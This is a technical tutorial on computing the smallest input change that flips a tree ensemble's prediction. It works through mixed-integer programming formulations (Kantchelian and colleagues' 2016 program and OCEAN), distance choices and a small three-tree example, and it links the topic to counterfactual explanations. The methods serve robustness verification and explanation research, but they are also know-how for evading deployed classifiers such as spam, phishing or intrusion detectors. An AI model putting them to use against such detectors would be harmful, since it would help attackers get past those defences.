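# Finding the Smallest Input Change That Flips a Tree Ensemble's Prediction: Mixed-Integer Programming, Relaxations and Heuristics

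## Tree ensembles and the smallest change that flips their prediction

A tree ensemble is a classifier that adds up the outputs of many decision trees and predicts a class from the total. The two best-known forms are random forests and gradient-boosted trees, which are introduced at the start of *Ensembles*, a chapter in the manual for scikit-learn, a standard Python machine-learning library. Khouna, Emine and colleagues note in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026) that both remain among the strongest predictors for many tasks on tabular data, where each input is a row of named numbers such as income, blood pressure or packet count.

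An accurate classifier can still change its prediction when the input changes slightly. An altered input that receives a different predicted class from the original is an evasion, and the distance from an input to its nearest evasion is the minimal perturbation, written r*. If r* is small, a measurement error or a spammer's small edits to a message can flip the prediction.

The size of the smallest change that flips a prediction varies a good deal in practice. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, trained seven kinds of model to tell handwritten 2s from 6s. Their boosted trees and random forest misclassified at most 0.25% of the test images, yet on 100 correctly classified digits these two models were the easiest to evade under every distance tried. That result is a decade old and covers one task, and recent results are mixed. *Robustness,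 Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) reports a median minimum evasion cost of 2 units, on its own scale, for both a random forest with 95% accuracy and logistic regression. This suggests that the weakness there lies more in a few influential features that are easy to change than in the trees. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, got nearly the opposite result for network intrusion detectors. An exact search over changes that at most roughly doubled a typical feature showed that at least 99.8% of attack records had no evasion against a random forest, and for boosted trees the figure rounded to 100%. The attacker in that experiment could alter only 42 of 82 features, and Zaro suspects, without having checked, that the trees rely on the others. These results don't support a general conclusion about tree ensembles, so the robustness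 of a particular model has to be measured.

### Trees, forests and boosting

At each split, a decision tree compares one feature of the input with a fixed number, called the threshold, and the result determines which branch the input takes. Each path ends in a leaf, which holds the tree's output for every input that reaches it.

Random forest training randomizes each tree, typically by giving it its own resample of the data and considering a random subset of features at each split. The trees then make partly different errors, some of which cancel when the forest combines their outputs. In Breiman's original version, each tree casts one vote for a class, while scikit-learn averages the trees' class probabilities. Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, call these schemes hard and soft voting. The same trees can give different predictions under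 the two schemes, so the smallest input change that flips the prediction can also differ.

Gradient boosting builds its trees one after another, and each new tree corrects the errors left by the sum of the earlier ones. The leaf values are real numbers and can be positive or negative. Most work on evasion refers to one implementation, XGBoost, which was already dominant when its developers described it. *XGBoost* (2016) reports that every top-ten team in the KDD Cup 2015, a data-mining competition, used it.

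With two classes, boosted trees and soft-voting forests can both be written as a sum of leaf values whose sign gives the class. Boosted trees already have this form, since they predict the positive class when the sum of their leaf values is above zero. A soft-voting forest predicts the positive class when the average probability over its trees is above one half, so subtracting one half from every leaf value puts it in the same form. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) treats both kinds of ensemble this way, and so can any method that uses only leaf values and thresholds.

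A small ensemble of three trees and two features, x1 and x2, will serve as the running example for every method:

- Tree A gives −2 if x1 is below 9, and +1 otherwise.
- Tree B gives −1 if x2 is below 10, and +2 otherwise.
- Tree C gives +2 if x1 is at least 6. If x1 is below 6, it gives −1 when x2 is below 12 and +1 when x2 is at least 12.

The class is the sign of the sum. The input is (4, 6), meaning x1 = 4 and x2 = 6. Tree A gives −2, Tree B −1 and Tree C −1, so the sum is −4 and the class is negative. An evasion is any point where the sum is positive. (No point gives exactly zero, so the example needs no rule for ties.)

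### Leaf boxes and cells

Every leaf has a leaf box, the set of inputs that reach it. Chen and colleagues construct these boxes by starting at the root, whose box is the whole input space, and walking down the tree. Each split cuts one feature's interval at the threshold and leaves the others unchanged, so a leaf box consists of one interval per feature, some of them unbounded. Tree C has three leaf boxes. The first contains the inputs with x1 at least 6 and any x2, the second those with x1 below 6 and x2 below 12, and the third those with x1 below 6 and x2 at least 12.

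An input reaches one leaf in each tree, so it lies in the overlap of those leaves' boxes. Trees A, B and C have 2, 2 and 3 leaves, which gives 12 combinations, but only seven can occur. For example, no input can reach both the +1 leaf of Tree A, which needs x1 to be at least 9, and a leaf of Tree C that needs x1 below 6. The attack in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) searches directly over the combinations whose boxes overlap.

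A finer division, which is easier to write down, cuts the input space at every threshold that any tree applies to a feature. The regions between neighbouring thresholds are called cells. In the example, the thresholds are 6 and 9 on x1 and 10 and 12 on x2, which gives three intervals per feature and nine cells. Two inputs in the same cell fall on the same side of every threshold, so each tree sends them to the same leaf. The sum of the trees' outputs is therefore constant within a cell.

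| x1 | x2 | Tree A | Tree B | Tree C | Sum | Class | Point nearest to (4, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 6 | below 10 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −4 | negative | (4, 6) |
| below 6 | 10 to below 12 | −2 | +2 | −1 | −1 | negative | (4, 10) |
| below 6 | 12 or more | −2 | +2 | +1 | +1 | positive | (4, 12) |
| 6 to below 9 | below 10 | −2 | −1 | +2 | −1 | negative | (6, 6) |
| 6 to below 9 | 10 to below 12 | −2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | positive | (6, 10) |
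| 6 to below 9 | 12 or more | −2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | positive | (6, 12) |
| 9 or more | below 10 | +1 | −1 | +2 | +2 | positive | (9, 6) |
| 9 or more | 10 to below 12 | +1 | +2 | +2 | +5 | positive | (9, 10) |
| 9 or more | 12 or more | +1 | +2 | +2 | +5 | positive | (9, 12) |

The standard attack on a neural network computes the gradient of the model's output with respect to the input and steps in the direction that changes the output fastest. This fails on a tree ensemble because the output is constant within each cell, so the gradient there is zero. It is zero at (4, 6) and still zero at (5.9, 9.9), close to two thresholds, because the sum there is still −4. At the thresholds, the sum jumps and has no gradient. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) points out that, for the same reason, the usual way to harden a neural network, training it on examples produced by a gradient attack, does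 not carry over to forests or XGBoost. The same study found XGBoost highly susceptible to a random search that needs only the model's scores, so the lack of a useful gradient does not protect it.

A search that changes only one feature can also miss a flip. Raising x1 to 6 lifts the sum from −4 to −1, and so does raising x2 to 10, so either change alone leaves the class negative. Making both changes raises the sum to +2 and flips the class to positive.

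Without a gradient, one can still search the cells, because there are finitely many. Only the point in each cell nearest to the input matters, and finding it takes no optimisation. A feature that already lies in the cell's interval stays unchanged, and any other feature moves to the nearer end of its interval. One could list the cells, discard those with the original class and keep the closest of the rest.

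The obstacle is the number of cells. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, calculate it by adding one to each feature's number of thresholds and multiplying the results, which gives 3 × 3 for the example. An image in the 2016 digit task had 784 pixels, so even one threshold per pixel would make 2^784 cells, a number with 237 digits. Many neighbouring cells share a class and can be merged into larger boxes. Khouna, Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Counterfactual Maps*, merge them once per model and then look up the nearest box of another class for each input, but the number of merged boxes can also grow exponentially in the worst case.

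### Four distances, four answers

Written out, the problem is

r* = the minimum of d(x, x′) over all inputs x′ whose predicted class differs from that of x,

where x is the original input and d measures distance. Kantchelian and colleagues work with four choices of d, and each favours a different kind of change:

- L0 is the number of features changed. It ignores how far each one moves, so it favours altering very few features, if need be by a lot.
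- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes. It too tends to concentrate the change in few features, but it charges for size.
- L2 is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. It favours several small changes over one large one.
- L-infinity is the largest single change. Once one feature has moved by some amount, every other feature may move as far at no extra cost.

When all features are 0 or 1, most of the differences between these distances disappear. L1 equals L0, L2 is the square root of L1, and L-infinity is 1 for every evasion. With numerical features, units also matter. An L1 distance that adds euros to years means little until the two are on a common scale, and r* depends on the scale chosen.

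The example is small enough to solve by enumeration. Six of the nine cells are positive, and they merge into three boxes: x1 at least 9; x1 from 6 to below 9, with x2 at least 10; and x1 below 6, with x2 at least 12. The points nearest to (4, 6) in these boxes are (9, 6), (6, 10) and (4, 12), respectively. No other positive point is closer than all three under any of the four distances.

| Evasion | Change in x1 | Change in x2 | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
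|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 6) | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| (6, 10) | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4.47 | 4 |
| (4, 12) | 0 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| r* (column minimum) | | | 1 | 5 | 4.47 | 4 |

The nearest evasion depends on the distance. Under L1 it is (9, 6). Under L2 it is (6, 10), at √(2² + 4²) = √20, about 4.47. Under L-infinity (6, 10) is also nearest, but not uniquely, because x2 has to rise by 4 and x1 can therefore end anywhere from 6 to 8 without adding to the distance. Under L0, (9, 6) and (4, 12) tie, since each changes one feature. A statement that a model has "robustness 5" is therefore incomplete unless it names the distance, and it is a mistake to rank two models by figures from different distances.

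How a tree treats a value equal to a threshold affects the last decimal of the answer. The example follows XGBoost's convention, which counts such a value as above the threshold. Every nearest evasion in the example is reached by raising input values, so each minimum is a point that exists. If the input had to drop below a threshold, it could get arbitrarily close to the threshold, but there would be no closest point. Kantchelian and colleagues deal with this by stepping 0.0001 past the threshold. Scikit-learn counts a value equal to a threshold as below it, and software that confuses the two conventions can report an evasion that fails on the real model.

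### Upper bounds, lower bounds and exact values

A large ensemble has too many cells to list, and many methods bound r* instead of computing it exactly. An attack searches for an evasion, and the distance of any evasion it finds is an upper bound on r*, because r* is the distance to the nearest one. Verification proves that no evasion exists within some distance, which is a lower bound on r*. An exact method closes the gap between the two bounds and so finds r*.

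Suppose an attack on the example changes one feature at a time and measures L2 distance. It finds (9, 6) at distance 5 and (4, 12) at distance 6, so it reports 5. The true minimum is 4.47, at a point the attack never visits. An attack that misses the optimum always overestimates r*, which makes the model look more robust than it is. For the same reason, a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. A crude lower bound is just as easy to get. The threshold nearest to the input is x1 = 6, at distance 2, so every point closer than 2 lies in the original cell and keeps the original class. This bound underestimates the model's robustness. Together, the two results show that r* is between 2 and 5.

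Many studies check only whether any evasion exists within a given distance ε, rather than finding the smallest distance r*. Zaro's percentages are the shares of records for which provably no such evasion exists. Chen and colleagues observe that the two problems are about equally hard, because repeating the check while halving the range of possible distances closes in on r*.

Exact values of r* usually come from solving a mixed-integer linear program, or MILP, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Here, the whole-number variables record on which side of each threshold the new input falls. A solver is general-purpose software, such as Gurobi or CPLEX, that searches for a provably optimal solution to any such program. It uses the LP relaxation, which is the same program without the whole-number restriction. The relaxation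 is much easier to solve, and its optimum is never higher than the true one. Justin, Sun and colleagues (2025), in the tutorial *Mixed-Integer Optimization for Responsible Machine Learning*, say that the gap between the two optima is a better guide to a program's difficulty than the number of variables. Finding r* is NP-complete in general, so a solver may run for a very long time. If it is stopped early, the best evasion found so far still gives an upper bound on r*, and the solver's own bound gives a lower one.

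### The same problem in research on explanations

A separate literature solves this minimisation for people whom a model has turned down. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change that would have given a person a different decision. In an example from Parmentier and Vidal, the bank would have granted the loan if the applicant's annual revenue had been $40,000 instead of $30,000. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) writes adversarial examples (the usual name for evasions in security research) and counterfactual explanations as one constrained optimisation problem, and adds that the choice of distance shapes the result in both. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods from the two fields are equivalent, and bound how far their solutions can differ when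 they are not.

Researchers disagree about how alike counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are beyond their shared formula. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, accepts the formula but holds that an adversarial example must also be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual may be correctly assigned to the other class. In Freiesleben's example, a loan applicant could learn that a higher salary and one fewer loan would have secured the credit. The applicant could also get the credit by inventing two pets on the form, but only this second change would cause a misclassification. The aims also differ. According to the review *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), an attacker on an image classifier wants a change nobody notices, while an explanation should alter few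 features, in ways the person can achieve.

Counterfactual explanation and robustness measurement differ in how the answer is used and which changes are allowed, but both search over the same cells. This is why some of the best exact software for measuring the robustness of tree ensembles comes from work on explanations. Counterfactual methods often rule out implausible or impossible changes, which removes candidates, so the distance they report can exceed the unrestricted r* and is then only an upper bound on it. Approximate methods add further error. In *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, Khouna and colleagues cite heuristics whose explanations were more than ten times as far away as the optimum.

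## Writing the search as a mixed-integer linear program

Kantchelian and colleagues (2016) described all the cells at once with a set of linear constraints. Their program has one variable per threshold and one per leaf, and the solver looks for the setting of these variables that flips the class with the smallest input change. The numbers of variables and constraints grow in proportion to the size of the ensemble, not the number of cells. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (Cascioli, Devos and colleagues, 2024) still described this program as the most frequently used method for checking the robustness of tree ensembles.

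### A binary variable for each threshold

Each distinct threshold on a feature gets a binary variable, which is 1 if the new input is below the threshold and 0 otherwise. The running example needs four variables: p1 and p2 for the thresholds 6 and 9 on x1, and q1 and q2 for the thresholds 10 and 12 on x2. At the original input (4, 6), all four equal 1.

If several trees split the same feature at the same threshold, they share one variable for that threshold, so the input falls on the same side in all of them. A feature that takes only the values 0 and 1 needs just one variable, however many trees use it, because every threshold between 0 and 1 separates the same two values.

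Different thresholds on one feature also depend on each other. A number below 6 is below 9 as well, so p1 = 1 must imply p2 = 1, and the linear constraint p1 ≤ p2 says exactly that. For a feature with K thresholds in increasing order, the program needs K − 1 such constraints:

p1 ≤ p2 ≤ … ≤ pK.

Only K + 1 settings satisfy the chain, one for each interval that the thresholds create. In the example, the constraints p1 ≤ p2 and q1 ≤ q2 reduce the 16 possible settings of the four binary variables to nine, one for each cell.

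### A continuous variable for each leaf

The leaf variables are 1 for the leaf that the input reaches and 0 for the others. The example has seven:

| Leaf variable | Inputs that reach the leaf | Leaf value |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | x1 below 9 | −2 |
| A2 | x1 at least 9 | +1 |
| B1 | x2 below 10 | −1 |
| B2 | x2 at least 10 | +2 |
| C1 | x1 at least 6 | +2 |
| C2 | x1 below 6, x2 below 12 | −1 |
| C3 | x1 below 6, x2 at least 12 | +1 |

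In each tree the leaf variables must sum to one, for instance C1 + C2 + C3 = 1. Two inequalities per split then tie the leaves to the thresholds. If p is the variable of the split's threshold, they are

(sum of the leaf variables on the "below" side) ≤ p ≤ 1 − (sum of the leaf variables on the other side).

When the active leaf is on the "below" side, the left-hand sum is 1, so p must be 1. When it is on the other side, the right-hand expression is 0, so p must be 0. If the input's path doesn't pass through this split, both sums are 0 and the inequalities leave p free. Every path passes through the root split, so its two sums add up to 1 and the inequalities become an equation.

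Tree C has two splits. Its root compares x1 with 6, which gives C2 + C3 ≤ p1 ≤ 1 − C1. The lower split compares x2 with 12, which gives C2 ≤ q2 ≤ 1 − C3.

One could instead constrain the leaves one at a time, with C2 ≤ p1 and C3 ≤ p1. This allows the same integer solutions but weakens the LP relaxation. C2, C3 and p1 could then all equal one half, which puts Tree C's entire weight on leaves that need x1 below 6 even though p1, the indicator for x1 being below 6, is only one half. The summed constraint rules this out, because C2 + C3 = 1 requires p1 = 1.

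Leaf variables can be continuous between 0 and 1 because the threshold variables already determine them. Once every threshold variable is 0 or 1, they select one path down each tree. At each split on that path, one of the two inequalities forces all the leaves on the wrong side to 0. Only one leaf remains, and its variable must equal 1 because the tree's leaf variables sum to 1. Kantchelian and colleagues declare the leaf variables continuous so that branch and bound, the solver's exact search, has fewer variables to branch on. In the example, it has four instead of eleven.

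What remains is the requirement that the class changes. Multiplying each leaf variable by its leaf value and adding up gives the ensemble's output, so for an input in the negative class the constraint is

−2·A1 + A2 − B1 + 2·B2 + 2·C1 − C2 + C3 ≥ 0.

For an input in the positive class, the inequality is reversed. If the software adds a constant base score to the trees' outputs, this sum must include it. Solvers accept "at least" but not "strictly more than", so a sum of exactly zero would satisfy the constraint even though the ensemble assigns it to the negative class. Khouna and colleagues deal with ties by requiring a small positive margin. The example has no ties, so its constraint is correct without one.

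### What each move costs

The objective has to express distance in terms of the threshold variables alone, since the new feature values do not appear in the program. This works because only the nearest point of each cell matters. Take one feature with K thresholds, and let c_i be the cost of moving it to its i-th interval. Interval 0 lies below the lowest threshold and interval K at or above the highest. The interval that contains the original value costs nothing. For the others under L1, c_i is the distance from the original value to the nearer end of the interval. One can compute all these numbers before the solver starts. The cost of the feature is then

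c_K + the sum over k = 1 to K of (c_{k−1} − c_k)·p_k.

To see that this is right, suppose that the feature lands in interval i. Then p_1 to p_i are 0 and p_{i+1} to p_K are 1, so the sum keeps only the terms from k = i + 1 onwards:

(c_i − c_{i+1}) + (c_{i+1} − c_{i+2}) + … + (c_{K−1} − c_K).

Everything cancels except c_i − c_K, and adding the constant c_K leaves c_i.

In the example, x1 starts at 4, so its three intervals cost 0, 2 and 5 and its share of the objective is 5 − 2p1 − 3p2. The value of x2 starts at 6, its intervals cost 0, 4 and 6, and its share is 6 − 4q1 − 2q2. The L1 objective is their sum:

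11 − 2p1 − 3p2 − 4q1 − 2q2.

Each coefficient is the amount that crossing one threshold adds to the distance. Raising x1 past 6 turns p1 from 1 to 0 and adds 2, and raising it past 9 adds another 3. Khouna and colleagues use the same weights in a different kind of program, MaxSAT, where each violated logical condition adds a penalty. Each threshold crossed violates one condition, so the penalties add up to the L1 distance.

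A coefficient changes sign when its threshold lies below the original value. If x1 started at 7 instead of 4, the smallest changes that reach its three intervals would be 1, 0 and 2, ignoring the tiny step needed to get strictly below 6. The formula then becomes 2 + p1 − 2p2, which correctly equals 1 below 6, 0 between 6 and 9, and 2 from 9 upwards.

Implementations of the 2016 paper's method should use the form above, because the paper's equations for the coefficients appear to be shifted by one index around the original value, which would assign the zero cost to the wrong interval. The objectives in the paper's own small example agree with the form above.

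Each c_i is a number attached to an interval, so it can represent any distance that is a sum over features, and it can weight features differently. For L0, c_i is 1 for every interval except the original one, where it is 0. For L2, the program minimises the squared distance, so the coefficients for x1 become 0, 4 and 25, and the square root of the minimum gives the L2 distance. The objective stays linear because the squares are computed before the solver runs.

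The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single feature rather than a sum over features, so it needs one more continuous variable, u, and one more constraint per feature. Each constraint requires that feature's term in the L1 distance to be at most u. The program minimises u, which equals the L-infinity distance at the optimum.

| Distance | Objective for the input (4, 6) | At (9, 6) | At (6, 10) | At (4, 12) |
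|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 2 − p1 − q1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| L1 | 11 − 2p1 − 3p2 − 4q1 − 2q2 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| L2, squared | 61 − 4p1 − 21p2 − 16q1 − 20q2 | 25 | 20 | 36 |
| L-infinity | u, with 5 − 2p1 − 3p2 ≤ u and 6 − 4q1 − 2q2 ≤ u | 5 | 4 | 6 |

The smallest entries in the four rows are 1, 5, 20 and 4, which match the values of r* found by enumeration.

### The complete program for the running example

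Under L1, the solver receives the following program.

| Part | Expression |
|---|---|
| Minimise | 11 − 2p1 − 3p2 − 4q1 − 2q2 |
| Order of thresholds | p1 ≤ p2 and q1 ≤ q2 |
| Tree A | A1 + A2 = 1 and A1 ≤ p2 ≤ 1 − A2 |
| Tree B | B1 + B2 = 1 and B1 ≤ q1 ≤ 1 − B2 |
| Tree C | C1 + C2 + C3 = 1, C2 + C3 ≤ p1 ≤ 1 − C1, and C2 ≤ q2 ≤ 1 − C3 |
| Flip | −2·A1 + A2 − B1 + 2·B2 + 2·C1 − C2 + C3 ≥ 0 |
| Variable types | p1, p2, q1, q2 equal 0 or 1; all leaf variables lie between 0 and 1 |

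The program has four binary variables, seven continuous ones and 14 constraints, counting each double inequality as two. The optimum has p1 = p2 = 0 and q1 = q2 = 1. These values put x1 at 9 or above and x2 below 10, and they select the leaves A2, B1 and C1, whose values sum to 1 − 1 + 2 = 2. The objective is 11 − 4 − 2 = 5. The solution identifies a cell, and the evasion is (9, 6), the point in that cell nearest to the input.

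The ordering constraints exclude settings that no input can produce. Without them, the solver could set p1 = 1, p2 = 0, q1 = 1 and q2 = 0, which would require x1 to be both below 6 and at least 9, and x2 to be both below 10 and at least 12. This setting also has an objective value of 5 and gives a sum of +1, so it would tie with the true optimum and the solver could return it instead.

The program shrinks if one uses the root equations to eliminate variables. Tree A's constraints imply A1 = p2, Tree B's imply B1 = q1, and Tree C's imply C1 = 1 − p1 and C3 = p1 − C2. After these substitutions the ensemble's output is

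5 − p1 − 3p2 − 3q1 − 2·C2.

The only remaining leaf variable is C2, which the constraints make equal to 1 exactly when p1 and q2 are both 1. The problem now contains only C2 and the four binary variables. Setting them all to 1 gives 5 − 9 = −4, the output at the original input. Solvers make such simplifications automatically before searching.

### Why the program needs no large constants

There is a more obvious way to write the problem, which keeps the new feature value in the program as a continuous variable, say x1′. The solver then needs a constraint that says "if p2 = 0, then x1′ is at least 9" and that has no effect if p2 = 1. The usual device is a large constant M:

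x1′ ≥ 9 − M·p2.

With p2 = 0 this is the intended condition. With p2 = 1 and M = 100, it only requires x1′ to be at least −91, which excludes nothing of interest. Such "big-M" constraints are correct for whole-number solutions but weaken the relaxation, where the solver may set p2 to 0.05. The constraint then becomes x1′ ≥ 4, which the original input already satisfies. The solver can then place 95% of tree A's weight on the leaf for x1 at least 9 while x1 is unchanged and the distance is zero.

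In the program of Kantchelian and colleagues, the same fractional value, p2 = 0.05, makes x1 add at least 5 − 0.10 − 0.15 = 4.75 to the objective, because p1 cannot exceed p2. A smaller constant reduces the problem without removing it. If x1 can never be negative, M = 9 is the smallest constant that works, and the relaxation can still lower p2 to 5/9 without increasing its objective. The same value adds at least 2.22 to the 2016 objective. The solver relies on the relaxation to discard parts of the search, so these differences directly affect how much work it has to do.

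Loose constants weaken big-M relaxations in general. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, give two formulations of a single neuron in a neural network and note that the big-M version is compact but has a weak relaxation when its constants are loose. Trees are easier to formulate without such constants, because a formulation can work with intervals instead of feature values and so doesn't need to link the two. Kantchelian and colleagues note that this makes the encoding slightly more complex.

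The 2016 program assumes that each split tests a single feature. Its list of intervals per feature cannot represent oblique splits, which compare a weighted sum of several features with a threshold. Parmentier and Vidal handle these splits with big-M constraints and give formulas for the smallest valid constants.

### More than two classes

With several classes, each leaf holds one score per class. The ensemble adds up the scores of the active leaves, plus any base score, and predicts the class with the highest total. Each class total is a linear expression in the leaf variables, and only the flip constraint has to change.

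To reach a particular class, the program needs one constraint for each other class, requiring the target's total to exceed that class's total. Parmentier and Vidal write it this way, as do Khouna and colleagues, because an explanation usually concerns one desired decision, such as an approved loan.

The minimal perturbation r* must meet a weaker condition, since the new prediction can be any class other than the original. One can solve a program for each possible target and keep the smallest distance. Each program needs only one pairwise constraint, that the target's total exceeds the original class's total. Suppose that the original class is R and that a point has totals of 0.30 for R, 0.36 for S and 0.34 for T. This point is feasible in the program for target T even though the ensemble predicts S, which is acceptable because the prediction is no longer R. For ten classes, nine programs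 with one constraint each give the same r* as nine programs with nine constraints each.

A single program can also cover all the targets. It uses one binary variable per target to choose which constraint must hold and a big-M constant to switch off the rest, which makes the relaxation weak again.

Published distances for models with several classes depend on how the experiment chose the target class. In the benchmark of Khouna and colleagues, the target is a random class other than the original one. The program finds the exact distance to that class, but another class may be closer, so the distance is an upper bound on r*.

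### The size of a realistic program

A binary tree has one more leaf than it has splits. For an ensemble with T trees, S splits in total and D distinct thresholds across n features, the two-class program therefore has exactly S + T leaf variables, along with at most D binary variables. It has D − n constraints for the ordering, T for the sums, 2S for the splits and one for the flip. The running example has T = 3, S = 4, D = 4 and n = 2, which again gives 2 + 3 + 8 + 1 = 14 constraints.

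The boosted model in the 2016 digit experiment had 1,000 trees of depth 4. A full tree of that depth has 15 splits and 16 leaves, so the program has at most 15,000 binary variables, 16,000 leaf variables and about 46,000 constraints. These counts are lower when thresholds coincide or branches stop early. Solvers routinely load programs of this size but may not solve them quickly, because the search over 15,000 binary variables can be enormous.

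The number of non-zero coefficients grows somewhat faster than the number of constraints, because each leaf appears in an inequality for every split on its path. A leaf at depth 8, for example, appears eight times. This repetition adds many coefficients in deep trees, and Parmentier and Vidal's formulation removes it.

### OCEAN: binary variables on the branches

OCEAN, Parmentier and Vidal's 2021 formulation, starts by modeling the path that the input takes through each tree as a flow. Every node has a continuous variable between 0 and 1 for the flow into it. The root's flow is 1, and the flow into each split node equals the sum of the flows into its two children. If all the flows are whole numbers, the nodes with flow 1 form a single path from the root to a leaf.

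OCEAN keeps the flow from dividing by using one binary variable, λ, for each depth of each tree. One per depth is enough because a path meets at most one split at each depth, so a full tree of depth 5 needs only five of these variables for its 31 splits. The flows from the splits at a given depth into their left children must sum to at most λ, and the flows into their right children to at most 1 − λ. If λ is 1, nothing can go right, so the whole unit goes left. Applied from the root down, these constraints force every flow to be 0 or 1, so the flow variables don't need to be declared binary.

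The paths through the trees must also be consistent with a single input. OCEAN ensures this with a chain of continuous variables for each numerical feature. The thresholds divide the feature's range into stretches, and each variable, μ, gives the fraction of one stretch that the feature's value fills. Suppose x1 ranges from 0 to 15 and has thresholds at 6 and 9. Its stretches are 0 to 6, 6 to 9 and 9 to 15, and a value of 7.5 gives μ values of 1, 0.5 and 0. No stretch may be fuller than the one before it. If any tree's path goes right at 6, the first stretch must be full and the second at least slightly filled. If any path goes left at 9, the third must be empty. Adding up the filled lengths recovers the feature's value, 6 + 1.5 = 7.5.

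The solver in the 2016 program chooses which side of each threshold the input lies on, and this determines the leaves, whereas in OCEAN it chooses which branches the path takes in each tree, and this determines the feature values. The table compares the sizes of the two programs for 100 trees of depth 5, a common setting in research on counterfactual explanations. The figures assume full trees, numerical features, two classes and no threshold shared between splits, so they are upper bounds for the 2016 program.

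| | Kantchelian and colleagues | OCEAN |
|---|---|---|
| Binary variables, running example | 4 | 4 |
| Binary variables, 100 trees of depth 5 | up to 3,100 | 500 |
| Continuous variables for leaves or paths | 3,200 | 6,300 |
| Continuous variables for feature values | none | about 3,100 |
| Constraints | up to about 9,400 | about 16,600 |

OCEAN has far fewer binary variables in this example but more of everything else. But with 30 yes-or-no features and 100 trees, the 2016 program has at most 30 binary variables, because all the trees share them, while OCEAN still has up to 500 branch variables. OCEAN therefore tends to need fewer binary variables when there are many distinct thresholds, and the 2016 program tends to need fewer when the trees share most of their thresholds.

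Parmentier and Vidal claim an exponential reduction in binary variables relative to the programs of Cui and colleagues (2015) and Kanamori and colleagues (2020), which use one binary variable for each feature level and one for each leaf. They prove that OCEAN's relaxation is at least as tight as Cui and colleagues'. On a census dataset with 100 trees of depth 5, OCEAN had 18,330 non-zero coefficients, compared with 163,605 for their reimplementation of the earlier approach. At depth 8, OCEAN had 127,755 and the reimplementation had 3,223,586. Neither the proof nor the experiments cover the program of Kantchelian and colleagues (2016), and the 2026 benchmark by Khouna and colleagues omits it too. This may be partly because the programs come from different research fields. In their survey, Vidal and Ferry discuss OCEAN under explanations and the 2016 program under robustness.

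The two programs also differ in how they handle distance. OCEAN keeps the feature values in the program, so L1 is linear, L0 needs two extra binary variables per numerical feature, and L2 makes the objective quadratic. Justin and colleagues advise that mixed-integer linear programs are generally much easier to solve than quadratic ones. Khouna and colleagues found that OCEAN fell furthest behind their own method under L2 on datasets with many numerical features. The 2016 program avoids a quadratic objective because its squared distances are constants. Parmentier and Vidal do not give an L-infinity objective, but a bounding variable like u would provide one. Their formulation sends a value equal to a threshold to the left, as scikit-learn does, so using it on an XGBoost model requires adjusting that convention.

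### Fixing the radius and maximising the score

A similar program computes how far the ensemble's output can move when the input changes by at most a distance δ. The distance becomes a constraint instead of the objective, and the flip constraint is dropped. If the original class is negative, the solver maximises the sum of the leaf values. A negative maximum means that no evasion exists within δ, so δ is a lower bound on r*. If the maximum is positive, the solver has found an evasion and δ is an upper bound. If the original class is positive, the solver minimises the sum instead, and the signs in these tests are reversed.

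Under L-infinity, fixing the radius δ greatly simplifies the program, because the input must stay on the same side of every threshold farther away than δ. With δ = 3 in the running example, x1 can lie anywhere from 1 to 7 and x2 from 3 to 9. This fixes p2 = q1 = q2 = 1 and leaves only p1 undetermined. The output 5 − p1 − 3p2 − 3q1 − 2·C2 is −4 if p1 = 1 and −1 if p1 = 0. The maximum is −1, so there is no evasion within distance 3.

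A few such checks are enough to find r* exactly under L-infinity, because the largest change always equals the distance from the input to some threshold. In the example, the candidate distances are 2, 4, 5 and 6. At δ = 4, the input can reach x1 = 6 and x2 = 10, where the sum is +2, so r* is at most 4. At δ = 2, the maximum sum is −1, so r* exceeds 2. No candidate lies between 2 and 4, so r* is 4. A model with 15,000 thresholds needs about 14 checks if each one halves the list of candidates. This shortcut is much less useful under L1 and L2, because the possible distances are sums over features and there can be far more of them.

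A solver can often finish a fixed-radius check without finding the true maximum. It keeps an incumbent and an upper limit on what any remaining solution could achieve. It can stop once the incumbent's sum is positive, which proves that an evasion exists, or once the limit falls below zero, which proves that none does. If time runs out first, the check is inconclusive. Cascioli and colleagues therefore record whether each tool they test finds an evasion, proves there is none, or times out. They also require an evasion to lie strictly closer than δ. By that definition the example has no evasion for δ = 4, and studies that treat the boundary differently can report different results for the same model.

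If the solver completes the maximisation, it returns the evasion with the highest score, which need not be close to the input. With δ = 5 in the example, it would return x1 = 9 and an x2 between 10 and 11, where the sum is +5, although (6, 10) is nearer. Cascioli and colleagues saw this difference in images of digits when they compared the 2016 program with Veritas, a heuristic search that optimises the score within a fixed radius. The altered digits from the 2016 program looked more like the originals, while the model misclassified those from Veritas with high confidence.

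## Adding costs and limits on what can be changed

The nearest evasion may have feature values that no real input could have. For example, if a fraud detector takes a customer's age, account type and number of payments, the program may return a customer who is younger than before, holds two mutually exclusive account types and made 6.5 payments. Kantchelian and colleagues work directly on the features and leave out feature extraction, the step that computes them from a message, a file or a person's records. This caused no problems with digit images, where each pixel is a feature and can vary independently, but features in tabular data often depend on each other.

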